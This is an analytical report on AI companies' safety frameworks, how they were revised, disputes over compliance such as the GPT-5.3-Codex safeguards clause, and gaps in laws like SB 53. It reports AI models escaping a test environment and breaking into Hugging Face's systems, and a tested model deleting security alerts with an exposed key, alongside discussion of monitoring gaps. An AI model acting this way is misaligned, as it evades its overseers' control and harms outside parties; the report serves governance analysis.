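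Some of the reasoning behind this conclusion is weak. The researchers found no demands partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no written policy could guarantee anything, however strict it was, so the method can't be used to distinguish a strict framework from a loose one. They also say that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, because it removed the "low" and "medium" levels from the framework. OpenAI said these levels had played no operational part. Removing them leaves the company free to release such models, but it's hard to see how that encourages their release. The paper also describes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, relying on the May 2024 announcement of its creation, but Altman left the committee that September.

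The finding about the chief executive's powers doesn't depend on any of this. A chief executive who rejects the advisers' recommendations is using a power that the framework grants, so the rejection itself would be hard to call a breach. The company can still treat its thresholds as binding in practice. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated the model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating, and wrote that Astra therefore required stronger safeguards.

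### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several companies measure their models' risk against that of competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework, as quoted by Coggins and colleagues, says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

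Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. OpenAI could then relax its filters to stop 50%, if it judged that this would hardly change the overall risk. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could relax their safeguards.

The argument for the clause is that strict filters achieve little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. This is persuasive if the rival's model is free to download, but less so if the rival charges for access or bans suspicious users, because loosening OpenAI's filters would then make the help easier to get. Under the clause, OpenAI makes this judgement itself, although it has a commercial interest in the answer. It must announce the change, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

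Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), what rivals do can add to the company's duties. Once Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or is about to have one, there are two situations in which it must delay development and release as needed:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
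- It has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can show that its own risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safeguards.

Neither duty applies if even one careless competitor is about as advanced as Anthropic, or if the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. The policy does make it harder to use a careless competitor as an excuse. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish an analysis of that comparison. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, must both approve the risk assessment.

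### How the frameworks have changed

Companies can also change a commitment before it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment without a log of changes. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. The change removed a standard that Grok 4 would have failed, but it wasn't a breach because the thresholds were only in a draft.

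OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. The second version limited systematic testing to risks that met five criteria, including that the risk be measurable and the harm sudden or irreversible. Three risks qualified. Persuasion, which OpenAI had graded for an earlier model, was not one of them, and nuclear and radiological weapons became subjects for research.

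In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and an incident in which one of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds to rate Astra.

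Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy more often and explained the changes in more detail. When it replaced the 2023 version in October 2024, it admitted that in a few cases it had not met "the full letter" of the old requirements (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, so the new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic justified by saying that rushed tests are worse tests. Some tests had not been designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold scale-up of the model, and the new version dropped that figure because, Anthropic said, nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. The breaches were small and the reasons are plausible, but in both cases the company changed the rule to fit what it had done.

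In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the same month it began applying the standard to some models. The standard had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for foreign states from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting round the model's filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. Although the timing invites suspicion, the company announced the change and gave a reason that outsiders could dispute.

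The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry standard if other developers don't. The company also sets nonbinding goals in a public roadmap and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

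Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because the capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example of the last problem, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. It openly weakened the commitment instead, which is more honest and lets critics see what was lost, but may not make the models any safer.

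*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, said that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. There is some evidence that non-binding goals can still produce work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its filters nearly three months before the target date, though Anthropic itself judged that it had met the goal.

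Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July 2026. One strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a risk report. Two changed the definition of the threshold for automated AI research, which a model can reach if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Under the July text, it isn't enough for AI to keep progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that, unless the models could also replace Anthropic's whole research staff. The company said it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic acceleration and has found this hard to define. That aim is reasonable, but the revision also means that AI could be doing a large part of the research before the threshold applies.

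### Separate documents for legal compliance

Both companies now have a document for meeting legal requirements alongside their voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

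| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes one incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks covered | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

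The legal document covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters, because the laws require it to. OpenAI's most important commitment in it is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. For most of the risks, the document describes three tiers of dangerous capability, but it doesn't tie specific safeguards to any tier. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

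OpenAI writes in its framework that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. This wording arguably satisfies SB 53's clause on outside assessors, but OpenAI could consult nobody and still be following the framework.

The firmest promises are about procedure. OpenAI repeats SB 53's deadline for publishing material changes. It also promises to reassess the framework at least once a year and to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. A regulator could prove that OpenAI had missed one of these deadlines much more easily than it could prove that a holistic judgement was wrong.

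Anthropic published its counterpart, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. Anthropic says the framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, AI sabotage and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. SaferAI scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of that policy that it will meet legal requirements through separate documents, so that the policy can focus on the gravest risks. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definition to the compliance documents.

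This division makes sense because the laws have their own definitions, and putting every legal detail into a company's main policy would make it harder to read. But the division also reduces legal exposure. If Anthropic abandoned the risk reports that only its voluntary policy requires, for example, it could argue that it was still following its framework under SB 53. California's Attorney General might reply that a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk also counts as a framework under the statute, whatever the company calls it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

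### The case for flexibility

Developers reply that they can't write precise commitments while the science is immature. Anthropic cites its experience with biological risk. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. If Anthropic's framework had relied entirely on one of those early tests, the company would have been committed to a measure that soon provided little information about the risk.

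Flexibility can also lead to more caution, as when Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards after inconclusive tests. A company that followed a precise rule literally could have waited for proof.

The argument from scientific uncertainty is strong for test methods and thresholds, where even the best existing practices scored only 39% in SaferAI's ratings. It is much weaker for governance, where the best existing practices scored 75% but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Scientific uncertainty doesn't explain these gaps, because a company doesn't need better science to name the person who can stop a release or to have its internal auditors check that staff follow the framework.

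### From text to conduct

This evidence concerns what companies' frameworks allow them to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure conduct directly. Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments to the US government, most of them in 2023, on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The researchers turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence.

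The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect. A point can also be misleading. One question was whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and a company can publish evidence of this without giving them any real influence.

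The version of the commitments that the first seven companies signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. Read literally, it did not cover a new model slightly less powerful than GPT-4. The version for the next eight signatories instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Developers' conduct can differ widely from what a reader of their frameworks might expect. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains. Reading the Preparedness Framework would not settle that dispute. Even when the facts are public, people can disagree about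 whether a company followed its framework's text, as they do over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Companies also sometimes do more than their frameworks clearly require. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, so nobody could have predicted from the text whether it would.

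## Disputes over whether developers kept their own frameworks

Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own safety promises when they released certain models. The companies usually answer that the promise didn't cover what they did, for example because the model wasn't a "frontier" model or the release was only an experiment. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex deserves the closest look because OpenAI published the rule, its interpretation of it and a fairly frank account of what it had done.

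### The disputed clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it OpenAI's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. For models at that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside OpenAI. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

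The instruction is in a table, next to a column that describes two risks from High cyber capability: attackers could carry out far more cyberattacks, and a model could get round the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to control it. The description of the second risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction.

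OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only asynchronously, so a monitor might flag a harmful action after the model had taken it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which the company argues that its protections for internal deployment are sufficient.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. The group reads the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards whenever a model has a High cyber rating. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

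OpenAI had already given its reading in a system card note on the day of the release. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

If the Midas Project is right about the clause, OpenAI has come close to admitting a breach. SB 53's good-faith exception might not help, because it covers a company's statements about its compliance, not a failure to comply.

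### What the text supports

The Midas Project has the better argument on the wording. The drafters limited some instructions in the safeguards column with conditions such as "for external deployment", so they could have limited this one by mentioning autonomy, but they didn't.

An appendix to the framework also addresses models that lack autonomy. It lists the claims OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the company is supposed to support with evaluations. OpenAI would hardly need this claim to meet the requirement if models without long-range autonomy were already exempt from it.

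OpenAI's best argument is based on the layout of the table. The instructions appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only misalignment risk described beside this instruction involves long-range autonomy. If that risk can't occur, a safeguard against it serves little purpose.

Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of several disputes, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

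But Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the ratings site AI Lab Watch, found the clause unclear in April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in its meaning. He wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and noted that long-range autonomy might turn out to be the crucial trigger. That makes it hard to dismiss the ambiguity as something OpenAI invented in February.

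The clause's purpose is easier to identify, since OpenAI wanted to stop a capable model from escaping control inside the company. If OpenAI had a reliable test for autonomy, both readings would serve that purpose about equally well, because it could run the test and either claim the exemption or use the result to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Without such a test, the Midas Project's reading is safer, because it would require OpenAI to prove that the model was harmless or protect itself against it.

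### How OpenAI judged autonomy

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

Other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attack scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI itself took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log the testers had left exposed, used it to delete the alerts, and then finished the attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours.

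However, OpenAI may well have been right about the model. The security company Irregular gave the model a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model consistently failed to reason coherently from one stage to the next or to adapt when its early assumptions were wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found strong sabotage skills but low rates of covert deception, and its sabotage tests had told the model to do the damage.

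OpenAI used different burdens of proof for the two halves of its own condition for applying safeguards, High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no definite evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule this out. But it took the lack of evidence of long-range autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The company also wrote that it could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from end to end, which is close to the framework's meaning of long-range autonomy.

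### When a company interprets its own rule

OpenAI wrote the clause, so it could say what it had meant by it. American courts face a similar problem with government agencies, which write regulations and later interpret them. For years, judges often deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept this practice but limited it. A judge should defer only if the text is still ambiguous after a serious effort to interpret it, and only if the agency's reading is a considered one, not a convenient defence of its past actions. Contract law is harsher on drafters, since a court may read an ambiguity against the party that wrote the words if nothing else resolves it.

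California's courts don't have to apply either rule to a safety framework, but both rules give reasons to be careful with an interpretation that a developer first offers when it needs it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation before anyone accused it. But in November 2025, OpenAI had already written in the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It could have clarified the clause then, when outsiders could still have objected before a release depended on it.

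A company can come to favour convenient readings of its framework without being cynical. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher notes that Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. But this pressure can more easily affect conclusions about a capability when the company has no good test for it, as with long-range autonomy.

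### What has happened since February

In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. On 28 May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the separate document it uses for SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). The framework keeps the definition of High cyber capability almost word for word but omits the misalignment safeguards, and it covers internal deployment only "in some cases". A critic with the same complaint about a later model would therefore have much less text to rely on.

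In July, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that they had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". His question is a good one under OpenAI's own reading, which requires the safeguards for a model with both capabilities if the company uses it internally on a large scale.

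The break-in shows that the danger described in the framework was real, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, and a security test may not count as large-scale internal deployment. In September, OpenAI said that, judging by later tests, the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the incident.

In August, OpenAI said that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, which gives some idea of how much computing power a company might save by reading such a clause narrowly. By November the monitoring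 covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI has moved a long way towards what its critics said the clause required, but has not accepted their reading.

### Whether OpenAI had to halt development

The Hugging Face incident also started an argument about the framework's top rating for cybersecurity, Critical. When a model reaches that rating, OpenAI must "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

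Calvin and Johnston thought the models that attacked Hugging Face appeared to qualify. Johnston conceded that the wording on severity left OpenAI room to disagree, since the attack may not have involved the most serious kinds of flaw. That objection would not affect the alternative test, which doesn't mention severity. Asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI told Nolan it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

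OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might be Critical. It held back its largest training run until 28 August while smaller work continued under stricter controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) compared the pause with the framework's commitment to halt.

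Whether this counts as halting depends on when the duty began. OpenAI can argue that it began with the final rating, by which time the company had set new requirements. A critic can reply that in February OpenAI had treated a model as High because it might be High, and that by the same logic it should have stopped all work on Astra on 7 August. Neither reading is absurd. The framework requires OpenAI only to have *specified* adequate safeguards before it resumes development. Read literally, this would let OpenAI restart once it had written the standard down, although other parts of the framework would still require working safeguards. OpenAI says it put its new requirements in place before it restarted the large run.

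### Google and the meaning of a release

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish its model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it left out important safety results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

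The label "experimental" is a weak defence, because a model that anyone can use is public in the ordinary sense. A better defence is that Google's promise to the White House contained no deadline, so a report three weeks late could still fulfil it. But the promise was meant to let people understand the limits of the systems they use, and for those three weeks millions of people could use the model without the report.

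SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model. But the statute's definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company could try to claim that exclusion for an "experimental" release, though it would struggle if the whole public had access.

A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gallagher compares this with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which overstates the change because the previous version of Deep Think scored 45.1%, but the increase is still large.

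When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later said that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. The timing makes that plausible, but outsiders can't verify it. If Gallagher is right, SB 53 may also have required Google to publish a transparency report a week earlier.

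### OpenAI and the meaning of a frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model", so it would not get one. The next day, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release".

Neither that promise nor the framework defines a frontier model. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples and leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's position was reasonable if "frontier" means its most capable models, because it released the stronger o3 two days later, with a system card. But in the same promise, OpenAI listed o3-mini, a small and cheap model, among the earlier releases for which it had published findings. A developer reading that list could fairly have expected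 a system card for GPT-4.1, which was better than GPT-4o at coding.

The omission probably added little catastrophic risk, but it left users without an early account of the model's ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI partly made up for this in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published some of the model's safety results on a new web page.

### xAI's deadline and its threshold for lying

The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. That month, xAI published a draft that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. xAI missed that deadline, 10 May, without comment and published the finished framework in August.

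Under its framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. The test uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else, for instance by telling it to act as a company's publicist. An answer that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie.

xAI used MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, to assess the risk of people losing control of a model. Honesty has some bearing on that risk, but MASK doesn't measure whether a model would sabotage its developers' work or evade their monitoring. The limit is also very lenient, since a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and pass.

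About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9%. The company justified this by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. As Gallagher points out, loss of control may be a greater concern with coding models, because they act on computer systems instead of just answering questions. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose dishonesty rate of 49% was just within the limit.

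### Breach, literal compliance or honest ambiguity

The cases involve most of the five ways of complying literally, and one of them involves none.

| Case | Way of complying literally | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Reinterpreting the text after the fact | Alleged breach, with the text on the critics' side but some real ambiguity |
| Astra and the duty to halt | Writing its own lenient rule | Honest ambiguity about when the duty began |
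| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card | Staying outside the definition | Literal compliance with a promise that had no deadline |
| Deep Think update | Staying outside the definition | Allegation that depends on which model Google was running |
| GPT-4.1 | Staying outside the definition | Mostly honest disagreement about an undefined word |
| xAI's draft framework | Providing the required thing in a form that doesn't serve its purpose | Literal compliance |
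| xAI's missed date in May 2025 | None | Plain breach of a voluntary promise |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Reinterpreting the text after the fact | Probable breach, unless the limit had an unstated exception |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | Writing its own lenient rule | Compliance with a weak rule |

None of these cases shows a model that passed a safety test and then behaved differently in use. There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok 4.1 to get under the limit, though the model's narrow pass might raise that suspicion.

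Precise promises led to the clearest findings. It is easy to check whether xAI published its revised framework by 10 May, or whether 71.9 exceeds a threshold of 50. The OpenAI and Google disputes last longer because they concern the meaning of words such as "frontier" and "release", which the companies left undefined.

### Why these cases can't show how common the conduct is

Nine disputes among a handful of companies are weak evidence of how often developers comply only with the letter of their frameworks. Nobody has checked every release against every promise, so there is no total to compare the nine with. The Midas Project brought several of them to public attention, and the number would probably change if the group had more staff or different priorities.

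Disputes also arise only where the documents are public, which makes open companies look worse. Some Seoul signatories never published a framework, so they don't face disputes over how they interpreted one. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because OpenAI published a specific clause, admitted that its monitoring fell short of the framework's standard, and pointed out the ambiguity. A company with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card could have behaved the same way without anyone noticing.

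It is particularly hard for outsiders to see how developers use their own models internally. OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Reports private, partly because some details could help attackers. Outsiders learned how limited OpenAI's monitoring had been only after its models had broken into another company.

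## Models and incidents that fall outside the wording of the law

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in, but according to state officials, SB 53 didn't require it to tell California. The act lists the incidents that developers must report, and this one was apparently not on the list. Every AI safety law has definitions that determine which models, companies and events it covers. Some companies arrange their affairs to stay outside a definition, or lobby legislators to narrow it. Others fall outside because the drafters had a different situation in mind.

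### Counting computing power

Whether a model meets SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations depends on which operations count. The statute includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. It doesn't mention computing done before the run, such as using another model to write the training data.

That work can be large. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text, and generating text takes about two. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then uses it to generate another 10 trillion, which make up half the training text for a student with 500 billion parameters.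 The student's own training run takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations, and fine-tuning might add 1 × 10^25.

| What the company counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training run | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus fine-tuning | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's writing of the data | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the teacher's own training | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

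The teacher took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train, so on the narrow count neither model is a frontier model, although the whole project used 1.5 times the threshold. Generating the synthetic data could also push the total over the threshold, even without counting the teacher's training. If the teacher wrote three versions of every text and the company kept the best, the writing would take 6 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to 1.3 × 10^26.

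*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data and abandoned runs. It criticises the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which recommend counting only end-to-end training and leaving out discarded branches. As an example of what a narrow count can miss, the paper cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct cost of under $6 million left out the cost of its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and no legal duty depended on it, so the omission was not an evasion.

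A full count is difficult too, because the same research can contribute to many models. Casper and colleagues accept that grey areas will remain, and propose that developers file an itemised account that an auditor can check. They would exempt free resources published by others, since a developer often can't find out what those took to make. But a company could exploit this exemption by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it. They therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

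The EU AI Act deals with part of the problem. One of its recitals counts synthetic data generation towards training, and its threshold of 10^25 is low enough to cover every row of the table. The threshold is also only a presumption, so the Commission can designate a model below it, using criteria such as the number of parameters or business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. California has no such power, so a model below 10^26 stays outside SB 53 until the legislature changes the definition.

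No developer is known to have kept a model's training compute under 10^26 operations to escape SB 53. The largest companies would gain little from trying, because one model above that threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. They could still release a smaller distilled model without a transparency report by counting its training compute narrowly.

### Revenue and release

The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could raise $10 billion from investors and train a model far above the compute threshold without having to write a safety framework, because investment isn't revenue. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and respect the act's whistleblower protections. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in February doesn't become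 a large developer until the following January. A model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, though the revenue test does spare small firms some paperwork.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is. At least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, and the public can't see that summary.

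The EU's Code of Practice lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, such as one that has completed a full risk assessment. For example, signatories don't have to bring in the independent evaluators they would normally need. To qualify, the new model must not raise materially different risks, must score no higher than the reference model on quick capability tests, and must have no known differences in design or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

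The clause spares a company from repeating months of work for a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, and differences it never looked for don't count as known. For example, a new model might match the old one on short tests of knowledge but be able to work unsupervised for much longer. The AI Office receives the developer's justification and can challenge it, which makes the clause safer than a private judgement. To do so successfully, though, the office would need good evidence of its own.

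### Chips designed to fit export limits

The US chip company Nvidia designed chips for China to stay below a limit in US export rules. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of AI chips that reached both of two limits. One was a processing score of 4,800, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for sending data to other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and sent data at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but sent data at 400. It later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800.

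Nvidia openly said that the A800 met the government's test. The restrictions were meant to limit China's access to computing power for advanced AI, and the new chips weakened them considerably. DeepSeek, for instance, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. But Nvidia had a fair argument, because a numerical limit defines what a seller may sell as well as what it may not, and the government had picked the numbers.

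A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data-transfer limit, so a high processing score alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also set a lower tier of restrictions, starting at a score of 2,400 for chips above a certain density. Nvidia then produced the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but it could read its memory faster, which helps when running a trained model.

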